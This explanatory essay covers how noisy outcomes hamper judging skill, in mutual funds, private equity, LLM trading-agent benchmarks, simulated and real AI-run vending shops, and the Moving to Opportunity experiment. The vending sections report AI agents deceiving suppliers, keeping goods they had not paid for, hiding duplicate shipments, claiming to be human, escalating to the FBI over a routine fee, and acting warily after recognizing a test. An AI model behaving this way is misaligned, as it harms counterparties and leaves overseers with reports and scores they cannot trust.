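Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested the methods of Kosowski and colleagues and of Fama and French on simulated data in which they knew which funds were skilled. The test used by Kosowski and colleagues, which simulated each fund separately, often found skill where there was none. The test used by Fama and French often missed real skill because of funds with short histories. In the shuffled months, a fund with 23 months of returns could end up with as few as 11. Extreme t-statistics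 are more common with so few months, so the test overstated how extreme the results of luck alone could be. When Harvey and Liu corrected this, the evidence for skill came out somewhere between the two earlier studies.

This dispute is about how many skilled managers exist, and thousands of records can help to answer that. But a client has to pick one manager. Even if Kosowski and colleagues were right, about nine of their 29 star funds would have become stars by luck, and the client couldn't know which ones.

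Skill may also disappear before anyone has confirmed it. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates that 75% of funds had an alpha of zero after expenses. It finds a significant share of skilled funds before 1996 but almost none by 2006. A client who had waited 16 years for proof of skill might have hired a manager who no longer had an advantage.

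### Private equity before the final sale

Private-equity funds buy whole companies and sell them years later, and a fund often lasts ten years or more. The companies have no stock-market price in the meantime, so the manager estimates their value. Suppose a fund has invested $100 million. After five years it has paid $30 million back to its investors, and the manager values the unsold companies at $120 million. The fund reports a return of 1.5 times the money invested, but four-fifths of that is an estimate. If the companies later sell for $80 million, the final return is 1.1 times.

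Managers usually ask investors to put money into the next fund while the present one still owns many of its companies. Investors then have to decide using the manager's estimates of what those companies are worth, and the manager benefits if the estimates are high. Auditors review the estimates, but a company that nobody has tried to sell has a range of defensible values. Investors can check how generous a manager's estimates are by comparing each company's last valuation with its sale price, but only for companies the fund has already sold.

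Cautious estimates can mislead too. A manager who changes the valuations only a little each quarter reports smoother returns than the companies' true values would give. If the reported variation is half the true variation, the information ratio doubles, and the fund seems to need only a quarter as many years to prove its skill.

### What developers claim for trading models

A trading agent is a program that gives a language model prices and news, asks it for orders and sends those orders to a broker or a simulator. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) surveys systems in which several such agents work together. Developers have claimed total returns from 23% to 405%. The highest figure, from a system called HedgeAgents, covers 2021–2023 and ignores trading costs. An agent that trades every day and pays 0.1% per round trip can lose 25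 percentage points of return a year.

Another system, TradingAgents, reported Sharpe ratios between 5.6 and 8.2. The Sharpe ratio is the yearly return above the cash rate divided by its volatility. It resembles the information ratio but doesn't remove market exposure first. By the same formula as before, these ratios give a t between 2.8 and 4.1 after only three months. But the test ran from January to March 2024 on Apple, Alphabet and Amazon shares, during a rally. Even if the result is too strong to be luck, it may not show skill, since the agent could have earned it by holding shares that were going up.

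*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by others to reproduce TradingAgents on five shares over one year. The Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. The expected t-statistic would reach 2 after 22 years at the first ratio and 83 years at the second, because halving the ratio quadruples the time needed.

Small changes to a test can reverse its result. The trading agent FinMem reportedly returned 23% on Microsoft shares, but Nguyen and Pham report that it returned −22% when re-tested over a slightly different period with trading costs included. Xu and colleagues found that FinMem's developers had chosen its risk setting by picking the one that earned most during the test period, which may explain the difference. Choosing a setting this way is the same mistake as hiring the fund manager with the best record when the managers differ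 only in luck.

Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies of trading models and found that none fully dealt with the timing of information, what the model remembered from training, how the researchers had chosen the shares, trading costs, or the choice of the best configuration. Of the ten papers that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more. These gaps leave little reason to believe the claimed profits, though they don't prove them false.

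### Ninety-one runs without a significant alpha

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tried to run the test that the developers had not. In this November 2026 benchmark, six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta traded shares in 56 large US companies in three replayed periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of January to November 2026. Each of the 91 completed runs started with $100,000 of simulated money. The model made decisions once a week after the market closed, could hold at most ten shares, and bought at the next morning's price plus costs.

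None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. In the median run, exposure to the market and to styles such as growth or recent winners made up 78% of the return (counting gains and losses by their absolute size). The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%.

The models' apparent successes came mainly from how much cash they held. All six lost less than the S&P 500 on average in 2022, because they had less than half their money in shares. In 2020 they had 69% in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A simple trend-following rule returned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any of the models.

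The alpha of a single run had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so a model with a true alpha of 5% would usually not have shown a statistically significant result. The average over all 91 runs is better evidence, but the runs were not independent, since they used the same three periods and often the same model. If they had been independent and the models had no skill, four or five runs should have looked significant by luck. None did, which suggests that many of the runs were much alike. Wang allowed for this in the interval for the average alpha by treating the 18 combinations of model and period as the units.

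Two runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in the random seed ended with profits 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The seed is a number that fixes some of the arbitrary choices in a run. In 2026 the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. Two runs with the same seed still differed by 5.4 points on average. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the code had changed slightly between some of the runs. A ranking based on one run of each model would have reflected luck to a large extent.

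Wang also scored the 9,101 individual purchases and sales, a much larger sample than the 91 yearly returns. Over the five trading days after a decision, about half beat the S&P 500. The average result was −0.10%, with an interval from −0.30% to +0.09%. Wang then replaced each share with a random one from the same industry on the same day, to see what an agent with no skill at picking shares would have earned. On average, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected from no skill.

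The models tended to pick shares with good news, but good news didn't predict the following week's returns. Two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines, and the result was not significantly worse when each company was paired with another company's headlines.

The benchmark comes from a single-author preprint, and other researchers still need to check it. The models were small or mid-size and had to answer once a week without tools. Three were run with only one seed per period. The 56 companies are among today's largest, so Wang chose them knowing they had done well. Held in equal amounts, they returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the S&P 500. This makes the models' failure to beat the market more striking, but the results may not apply to smaller companies, whose prices react to news more slowly.

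### Tomorrow's news in yesterday's test

In backtests of trading, as in backtests of forecasting questions, later news or the model's memory can reveal the answer. In finance, a leak of a few minutes can create a profit in the backtest. Suppose a company publishes good results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so they let the program buy at that day's 16:00 price using news that didn't yet exist.

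Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that needs no language model. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline about better results or a raised outlook, and bets against it after a bad headline. When Wang matched news to prices by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade. When Wang released each headline at the minute it was published and traded at the next morning's price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. They earned 103 basis points each in the flawed, date-matched test, and together they earned more than the rule's total profit.

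Wang's language models earned nothing extra from the evening headlines because they had to buy at the next morning's price, which already reflected the news. The leak therefore distorts a backtest most when the program can also trade at the price from before the news.

Leaks of later data into a model's inputs are also easy to miss. Wang planted 48 leaks in recorded runs to test the benchmark's safeguard, which replaces all data after a chosen day with random data and checks that the model's earlier inputs stay the same. The safeguard missed 12 of the leaks at first because the models did not trade on any of the chosen days in 2026. It caught all 48 after Wang moved the checks to days when the models traded.

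A language model can also remember the outcomes it is being tested on. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves, which measures how well their orders agree, was 0.69, and it got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after the end of its training data, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero.

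In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), the model didn't seem to use this memory in the trading benchmark, where its forecasts were no better when it could see the companies' real names than when they were hidden. The results differed in the second test, in which five models bet on shares just before 598 earnings announcements. Given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly called the direction of 59.2% of the moves before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. An agent based on Google's Gemini that could see the companies' names earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its cutoff and lost 25.5 after it. As with forecasting questions, a before-and-after comparison can't prove that memory caused the gap, but a profit that depends on knowing the names and disappears after the cutoff is a poor reason to give a model real money.

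### Other benchmarks and live trading

Other benchmarks have mostly given results similar to Wang's. StockBench tested models on the companies in the Dow Jones index from March to July 2025, after the models' training had ended. Nguyen and Pham report that most of the models did no better than simply holding the shares. In KTD-Fin, which hides company names and dates, most of what language models earned on Chinese shares came from market and style exposure.

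*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) shows larger differences between models. It gives them 633 requests to design a trading strategy and tests the strategies over five years. The best and worst models were 5.5 percentage points of yearly return apart, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro clearly ahead. An average over 633 tasks is much steadier than one of Wang's runs, so this gap may well reflect a real difference between the models. But all the strategies were tested on the same five years, most of which the models could have read about in training. The benchmark also compares returns, so part of the gap may come from exposure to a rising market.

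Live trading avoids these leaks, as live forecasting contests do. But a model released next year can't trade live on this year's days. LiveTradeBench, which lets models trade as prices arrive, ran for 50 trading days. Over that time, a manager with an information ratio of 0.5 has an expected t of 0.22. An expected t of 2 would require an information ratio of about 4.5.

The strongest live result in Nguyen and Pham's survey comes from QuantAgents, whose developers reported that it roughly doubled its money in Chinese and Hong Kong shares between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Its Sharpe ratio was between 1.76 and 2.02. Over nine months, that gives a t-statistic between 1.5 and 1.7, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

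### One investment

Profit is objective and a computer can calculate it automatically, but it doesn't meet Wei's condition of low noise. Suppose a skilled analyst picks shares that beat the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, and a typical share finishes the year about 30 points above or below the market. The analyst's pick will beat the market 53% of the time, and a random pick 50%. If a client initially saw a 50% chance that the analyst was skilled, one successful pick should raise that chance to 51%. The analyst would need about 900 independent picks, or 90 years at ten picks a year, before the expected t-statistic reached 2.

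A developer who used profit to train a trading model could simulate 900 trades in seconds. But the simulation would have to use past market data, which the model may have memorized, and trades made on the same day would not be independent.

An investor can check the fees, the trading costs, the share of money in the market and whether a manager has followed instructions as soon as the orders are in, without waiting for the outcome. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share of the model's money in the market fell by 30.3 percentage points on average, and it fell in all six pairs of runs. The rule's effect on profit was too noisy to measure.

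## A shop run by a language model: which decision earned the profit

An investor can at least see what each trade earned. A shopkeeper's bank balance at the end of the year combines the effects of thousands of decisions about orders, prices, refunds and suppliers, so nobody can tell from the balance which of them earned the money. Working out which earlier decisions caused a later result is called credit assignment, and it remains a problem even after the result is known.

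### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describes a simulated business that a language model runs on its own. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine. It looks for wholesalers on the web, orders by email, sets prices and directs a helper program that restocks the machine and collects the cash. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies and sets each product's normal price, its usual sales at that price, and how sharply sales fall when the price rises. The simulator adjusts sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the range of products, then adds random noise.

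The score was the model's net worth at the end, counting its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at its purchase price. Over five runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, and a person who played once for five hours finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In its shortest run, Claude told the helper to stock goods that hadn't arrived, treated the resulting errors as a system failure and announced that it was closing the business. It tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account.

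The choice of score also affected which run looked best. In the run with the highest net worth, Claude ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of restocking from its storeroom, so unsold stock piled up. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaced net worth with the bank balance after a simulated year as the score. Each simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the new version, suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428, xAI's Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235. Andon Labs estimates that a strong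 human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times Astra's result, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

Some of the gaps on the leaderboard may be luck. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than its predecessor, Opus 5, which averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 according to Andon Labs. Even if that ± is the standard deviation between single runs, and Opus 5.5 varied as much, the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is more than twice as large and seems less likely to be luck.

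*AutoVend* (2026) lists five more simulated-shop benchmarks, covering online stores and a supermarket, that score the seller mainly on the accumulated economic result.

### A real shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tried the same idea with real goods. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs staff did the physical work, and customers made requests on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

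The shop lost money for several reasons. Claude turned down $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claude bought a lot of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. For a day or so, Claude also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

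The December follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports much better results. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. But Anthropic had changed many things by then. It had switched to newer models, added a customer database, shown Claude what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It had also opened more machines and appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive.

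After Cash's appointment, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic writes that the shop may have started making money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it." It credits the compulsory checks with much of the improvement, which is plausible, but the customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals. We can't tell from the profit figures how much each of these contributed, because the changes overlapped and there was no second shop without them for comparison. Anthropic could have switched Cash on and off in randomly chosen weeks, though it would have needed many weeks to detect a modest effect.

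### One decision among a thousand

Suppose a shop makes 1,000 decisions in a year, and each changes the final balance by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A developer improves one decision, which raises the final balance by 1 on average. She runs the old and new versions of the shop n times each and compares the average balances.

The noise of 1,000 decisions adds up to a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32, in a single balance. The difference between the two averages therefore has a standard error of √(2 × 1,000/n). For the expected difference of 1 to equal 1.96 standard errors, she needs

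n = 2 × 1.96² × 1,000 ≈ 7,700 runs of each version.

If she could see what the changed decision had earned, the 1,000 in the formula would become 1, and she would need only about 8 runs. As with the two forecasters, these numbers of runs give her only a 50% chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, she needs about 16 runs if she can see what the decision earned and about 15,700 if she can't.

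The final balance is a much better test of a habit than of a single decision. If the improvement affects ten of the 1,000 decisions, the expected difference is 10 and the number of runs needed falls a hundredfold, to 77. If it affects all of them, one run of each version is plenty. So a leaderboard can rank whole models after five runs when the gaps are large, even though those five balances wouldn't show whether the model chose the right supplier in March.

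The real benchmark gives similar numbers. Andon Labs reports an average balance of $15,515 ± $1,074 for Astra. Suppose a better choice of supplier is worth $100. If the ± is the standard deviation between runs, the developer needs about 890 runs of each version to detect the gain. If it is the standard error of the average of five runs, she needs about 4,400. At $810 in computing fees per run, even the lower figure comes to about $1.4 million for the two versions.

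### Reducing the noise

Developers can get closer to the 8 runs in several ways. The table shows how much each measure of success would help in the thousand-decision example.

| What the developer compares | Decisions' worth of noise | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance | 1,000 | 7,700 |
| Final balance minus a prediction that removes 90% of the variance | 100 | 770 |
| Profit from this decision and the next 29 | 30 | 230 |
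| The decision's own result | 1 | 8 |

A baseline is an estimate of what the balance would have been anyway. If a hot summer lifts every shop's sales, subtracting the average balance of shops that had the same weather removes the summer's effect. Subtracting the average reward of a group of forecasts, as in training on resolved questions, works the same way. The baseline must not depend on the decision under test, or subtracting it will remove part of the decision's effect. A poor baseline that meets this condition does not bias the estimate, but it removes little noise.

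To get a learned value estimate, the developer trains a second model to predict the final balance from the shop's current situation. If the prediction is $9,000 before an order and $9,150 after it, the order is credited with $150 the same day. This works only if the predictions are accurate and the description of the situation includes everything that matters, such as a supplier's annoyance. The second model also learns from final balances, so the original problem of linking a final balance to earlier decisions arises in its training too. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) cites work by Kazemnejad and colleagues in which such models gave almost the same prediction for every early step of a long chain of reasoning.

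Discounting gives later rewards less weight. At 1% a day, a dollar earned 100 days after a decision counts as 37 cents. A vending machine sells something nearly every day, so a developer can judge a price change mostly by the following weeks' sales and ignore the noise of the rest of the year. This assumes that a decision's effects appear soon, so a model trained this way would undervalue a month of patient negotiation that makes every later order cheaper. Discounting doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end, because it gives early decisions less credit without showing which of them were good.

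In *RUDDER* (2019), Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose redistributing the final reward to earlier steps. They train a neural network to predict the final result from the sequence of situations and actions so far. Each step then gets credit for the change it causes in the prediction, and a final correction makes the credits add up to the true total. If the predicted balance jumps from $9,000 to $11,000 when the model signs up a cheap wholesaler, that step immediately gets $2,000 of credit. Because the total stays the same, the redistribution doesn't change which way of running the shop is best. In tests on Atari games, the method improved scores most in games with long-delayed rewards.

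The network can learn that a step matters only if the step appears in some runs and not in others. It can also credit the wrong step. If models tend to raise prices in hot weather, when sales are good anyway, the network may attribute the extra profit to the price rise instead of the weather. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the decision and the outcome. Having the model choose some prices at random would break the link between weather and price.

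Finally, somebody can label individual steps as good or bad, which is also a safety measure when the supervisor sees a step before it takes effect. After the shop's first month, Anthropic suggested something similar, training models with rewards for sound business decisions and penalties for selling heavy metals at a loss. Labels remove nearly all the noise but require someone who knows what a good step looks like. A program can compare the price of a metal cube with its cost, but it is much harder to tell whether Claude was right to raise the price of a Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95, the only time in the first month that it raised a price because of high demand.

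### How far back an outcome can reach

Emadi studies when a learner needs only outcomes and when it also needs step labels, in factories as well as in AI reasoning. In Emadi's terms, a learner under outcome supervision sees every step and the final result, and one under process supervision also sees whether each step was correct.

Take a process of H steps and two hypotheses about step t, that it was sound or that it contained an error. The two hypotheses predict different situations just after the step. Emadi measures the difference with the χ²-divergence, which takes each possible situation, squares the difference between its two probabilities, divides by the second probability and adds up the results. Call this number Δ². The main assumption is that every later step multiplies the divergence by at most η, a number below 1, because different situations often lead to the same next one. At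 the end, the divergence is at most η^(H−t) × Δ². To tell the hypotheses apart with rates of false alarms and misses that add up to no more than ε, a learner therefore needs at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² ÷ (η^(H−t) × Δ²) outcomes.

With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,600 outcomes for a step 50 places from the end and about 305,000 for a step 100 places from the end.

The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but Emadi sometimes treats the minimum number of outcomes it gives as enough. With the same η and Δ², Emadi writes that a million outcomes can reliably evaluate steps up to 110 places before the end. At that distance, even with the strongest signal the theorem allows, the best possible test has error rates that add up to about 63%, compared with 100% for guessing. To bring the total down to 10%, the step must be within about 87 places of the end, or closer if the signal is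 weaker.

The assumption of steady fading also doesn't fit every process. In the thousand-decision example, a dollar earned in January is still in the account in December, so the signal doesn't fade at all. Many runs are needed because the other decisions add noise, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of decisions. It grows exponentially when later steps overwrite earlier ones, as when a shop changes its prices every week and customers forget the old ones. Emadi also cites a result by Jia and colleagues (2025) that outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision, but not exponentially more, if the training data adequately cover the situations the system will meet.

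When signals do fade, regular checks help by bringing each step closer to the next piece of evidence. Emadi shows that evenly spaced checks are best if every step blurs the signal equally. With nine such checks in a 1,000-step process, no step is more than 100 steps from the next check or the final outcome.

Emadi's warning about how to combine step labels applies to proofs more than to shops. One mistake ruins a proof, and if each of 100 independent steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%. A shop can survive a bad order, so adding up the value of its decisions is usually reasonable.

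### Waiting costs less than untangling

In the example above, a developer needs 8 results if she knows which decision produced each one. Even if every result takes a year to arrive, she can make all the decisions in the same week and wait once. If she sees only final balances, she needs 7,700 runs, and getting the balances sooner would not reduce that number.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyzes how delay affects a learner in a bandit problem, where the learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. The learner's regret is how much less it earns on average than it would by always choosing the best option. When payoffs vary randomly around fixed averages, delay increases regret by an amount that depends on how many results are outstanding at once and doesn't grow with the total number of choices.

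Suppose a shop chooses between two prices for each customer, one of which earns $1 more on average, and learns each result 30 customers later. The delay costs it at most about $30 in total, whether it serves a thousand customers or a million. If the payoffs can instead change arbitrarily, even as an opponent might choose them, the same delay makes the usual guaranteed limit on regret (how much less the shop earns than if it had always charged the better of the two prices) between five and six times as large.

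These results assume that each payoff is labeled with the choice that produced it, and that one choice doesn't change the conditions for the next. Resolved forecasting questions come close to meeting both conditions, so thousands of forecasts can run in parallel. A shop's orders break the second condition, because today's purchase leaves less cash for tomorrow's. The manufacturer considering Brazil decides only once, so it has no later decisions in which to use what it learns.

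### What a simulator buys and what it misses

A simulator can produce in hours results that would take a real shop years. Most runs of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours, and a developer with enough money can start thousands at once. A single real shop would need 7,700 years to match the 7,700 runs per version. By August 2025, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven real machines, which had sold just over $14,000 worth of goods.

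In a simulator, a developer can also save the shop as it stood on day 100, try two different orders from that point and finish the year many times with each. If both versions face the same weather and customers, these add no noise to the comparison. The model's own randomness still adds noise, as it did between Wang's trading runs with the same seed.

Runs that repeat one starting point can also have correlated results. Emadi calculates that at a correlation of 0.2, 500 such runs give only as much information as five independent ones. The developer would learn a lot about what to order on that particular day 100 but little about how to order in general.

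Thousands of simulated runs can show precisely what a price rise earns if customers follow GPT-4o's estimates, but real customers may react differently. Anthropic writes that simulations "only get you so far", and its staff showed why when they talked Claude into giving away goods and nearly into a contract on the future price of onions, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in a test at the *Wall Street Journal*, Claude started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

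Some costs may also arrive after the simulated year ends, or never appear in the simulation. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 had cut the prices it really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. In a real business, suppliers might find out and refuse to deliver, or sue. GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying in any of its runs, but its balance alone could not have shown that it hadn't lied.

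A model may also recognize that it is in a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays an Andon Labs post about Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th in Vending-Bench 2. The model recalled from the original paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its suspicion may have caused this caution, but the final balance can't confirm that. The model had read how the simulated world worked, whereas a leak in a backtest reveals the answer to a question.

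Real businesses avoid these problems but provide very few results. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses, such as same-day printing of funeral programmes, and compete for real profit. The 15 businesses on its page had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. The business with the smallest loss had made no sales, so the ranking at that stage mostly reflected how little each one had spent.

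## A housing experiment whose result changed when the children grew up

Anthropic couldn't tell whether its AI chief executive had helped the office shop, because there was no shop without one to compare it with. In the 1990s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) built such a comparison into a housing policy by drawing lots. Seventeen years later, researchers had found no clear effect on anyone's earnings. Four years after that, a team including one of those researchers reported that children who had moved when they were young earned 31% more.

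### The lottery

Congress authorized the experiment in 1992, and HUD launched it in 1994 under the name Moving to Opportunity, according to HUD's *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program* (2012). Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, describe the design. By 1998, 4,604 families had joined in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. All had children and lived in public or similarly subsidized housing in neighborhoods with poverty rates of at least 40%. About a quarter of the parents had a job, and about three-quarters gave getting away from gangs and drugs as a main reason for signing up. A lottery put each family in one of three groups:

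- The experimental group got a rent voucher that they could use only in neighborhoods with a poverty rate below 10% for the first year, and counselors helped them look for a home.
- The Section 8 group, named after the existing federal program, got an ordinary voucher that they could use anywhere.
- The control group got no voucher but could stay in public housing.

Families had four to six months to find a home, and many never used their vouchers. Among children under 13, 48% of the experimental group and 66% of the Section 8 group moved with one. A year after the lottery, the control group's younger children lived in neighborhoods with an average poverty rate of 50%. For children who had moved with the experimental voucher, the rate was 36 percentage points lower. The gap narrowed as families in both groups moved again, but it still averaged 22 points over the rest of the children's childhood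 years.

### Confounding and the reason for drawing lots

Suppose HUD had given a voucher to anyone who asked and later compared the families who moved with those who stayed. A parent with a car and a steady job finds it easier to visit apartments and persuade a landlord, and her children may do well wherever they live. Her job affects both the decision to move and the children's later earnings, so it is a confounder. The simple comparison mixes two things:

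movers' earnings − stayers' earnings = effect of moving on the movers + (what the movers would have earned anyway − what the stayers earned)

Researchers can adjust the second part for things they have recorded, such as the parents' education, but not for things nobody wrote down, such as how worried a mother was about her son's friends.

Winning the lottery did not depend on a family's job, education or worries, so before the vouchers were issued, the winners differed from the control group only by chance. Such differences tend to even out over thousands of families. Chetty and colleagues compared the groups on characteristics that HUD had recorded before the lottery. Of 196 differences, 13 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about ten.

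### The offer and the move

The lottery decided who was offered a voucher, but families chose whether to use it. Comparing the control group with only the families that moved would therefore bring back confounding. Researchers instead compare everyone who got an offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they moved. This gives the effect of the offer, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect.

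For children under 13 at the time of the lottery, the offer of an experimental voucher raised average yearly earnings in early adulthood by $1,624, or 14%. If the offer did nothing for families who didn't move, the whole gain went to the 48% who did, so each child who moved gained about $1,624 ÷ 0.48 ≈ $3,400. Chetty and colleagues estimate $3,477, slightly more because the share who moved differed a little in the sample with earnings data. The $3,477 is the 31% gain when measured against the control group's average of $11,270, and a 34% gain over what the movers would otherwise have earned.

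Nobody can test the assumption that the offer did nothing for families who stayed. If counselors gave useful advice to parents who never moved, the true effect of moving is smaller than $3,477. A government can offer vouchers but can't make families use them, so the 14% is a better guide to what a voucher program would achieve. The 31% matters more to a parent deciding whether to use a voucher she already has.

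### What movers and stayers would have shown

The experiment also shows how wrong a simple comparison would have been. Because the lottery was random, about the same share of families in the control group as in the experimental group would have moved if they had received the offer, and the rest should resemble the families who got an offer and stayed. The table uses this to work out what the movers would have earned without moving, based on averages from Chetty and colleagues, rounded to the nearest $50.

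| Yearly earnings, experimental group | Children under 13 at the lottery | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Those who moved | $13,650 | $14,900 |
| The same people if they had not moved | $10,150 | $15,600 |
| Those who got the offer and stayed | $12,250 | $13,250 |
| Simple comparison: movers minus stayers | +$1,400 | +$1,650 |
| Effect of moving | +$3,500 | −$700 |

For adults, the simple comparison gives a gain of $1,650 from moving, while the experiment gives a small loss, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Parents who moved would have earned more than those who stayed anyway. For children, the simple comparison understates the gain by more than half, because the movers' children would otherwise have earned less than the stayers' children. Perhaps parents were more eager to leave if their children were already getting into trouble, though the estimates are noisy and the gap may partly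 be due to chance. Without the lottery, researchers wouldn't have known whether to adjust the comparison up or down.

Researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from this kind of comparison. Chetty and colleagues discuss a 2008 study by Clampet-Lundquist and Massey, which found that adults in the experiment who spent more years in low-poverty areas earned more. If the extra years had caused the higher earnings, the earnings gap between the voucher and control groups should have widened as the voucher group spent more time in low-poverty areas. Chetty and colleagues found that the gap stayed close to zero for ten years.

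### What researchers found, and when

HUD published an interim evaluation, *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration*, in September 2003. It published the final one, *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation* by Sanbonmatsu, Ludwig and colleagues, in November 2011. Lawrence Katz, the final evaluation's principal investigator, later co-wrote the 2016 study. The table shows how the findings changed with the date and the people studied.

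| Time of measurement | People studied | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.5 years after the lottery | Boys who were young at the lottery | Fewer behavior problems |
| First 3 years | Children aged 13 to 18 at the lottery | Less crime and fewer behavior problems |
| 10 to 15 years | Adults | Better physical and mental health and greater wellbeing, but no clear effect on earnings |
| 10 to 15 years | Boys who were young at the lottery, now teenagers | Somewhat worse than the control group in education and risky behavior |
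| 2008 to 2012 | Children under 13 at the lottery, now 24 or older | Earnings 31% higher for those who moved |
| 2008 to 2012 | Children aged 13 to 18 at the lottery | No earnings gain, perhaps a loss, and fewer in college |

The older children's early behavior wrongly suggested that the policy would help them, and the younger boys' teenage years wrongly suggested that it would harm them. Economists who predict long-run effects from early measurements could make similar mistakes.

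People drew conclusions from the 2011 results without waiting for the children to grow up. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science research, concluded in a summary that housing alone was not enough to reverse the harm of concentrated poverty. PRRAC, a civil rights group, pointed to lower rates of obesity and diabetes among women in *Interpreting the new Moving to Opportunity results* (2011) and called for reform of the voucher program. Both readings were reasonable, but neither could take the children's adult earnings into account.

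The 2011 evaluation measured young people's earnings between the ages of 16 and 21, when many were still studying. It also pooled the younger and older children, so the gains of one group canceled the losses of the other. Chetty and colleagues linked the participants to federal tax records up to 2012 and counted earnings only from age 24. They also calculated what they would have found with data up to 2008, when only 552 of the younger children were old enough. The estimated gain from the offer was $1,841, with a 95% interval from a loss of about $800 to a gain of about $4,500. By 2012, 2,922 of the younger children were old enough, and the estimate was similar, at $1,624, but less noisy because of the larger sample.

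Researchers got answers about adults and younger children at different times. By 2011 they had a fairly firm answer about adults' earnings, which tax records later confirmed. An answer about the younger children came in May 2015, when Chetty and colleagues first released their results, 21 years after the first vouchers. A child who was eight when the 2011 evaluation appeared was about twelve by then, almost too old to benefit from a move.

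The younger children's lifetime earnings are still unknown. Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving at about age eight adds $302,000 over a working life, but they assume that the 31% gain lasts until retirement. In 2012, the oldest people in the younger group were only about 30. Another 2,673 children in the experiment were too young for the analysis. By 2026, even those who were babies in 1998 are about 28, so researchers could repeat the calculation with current tax records and include everyone.

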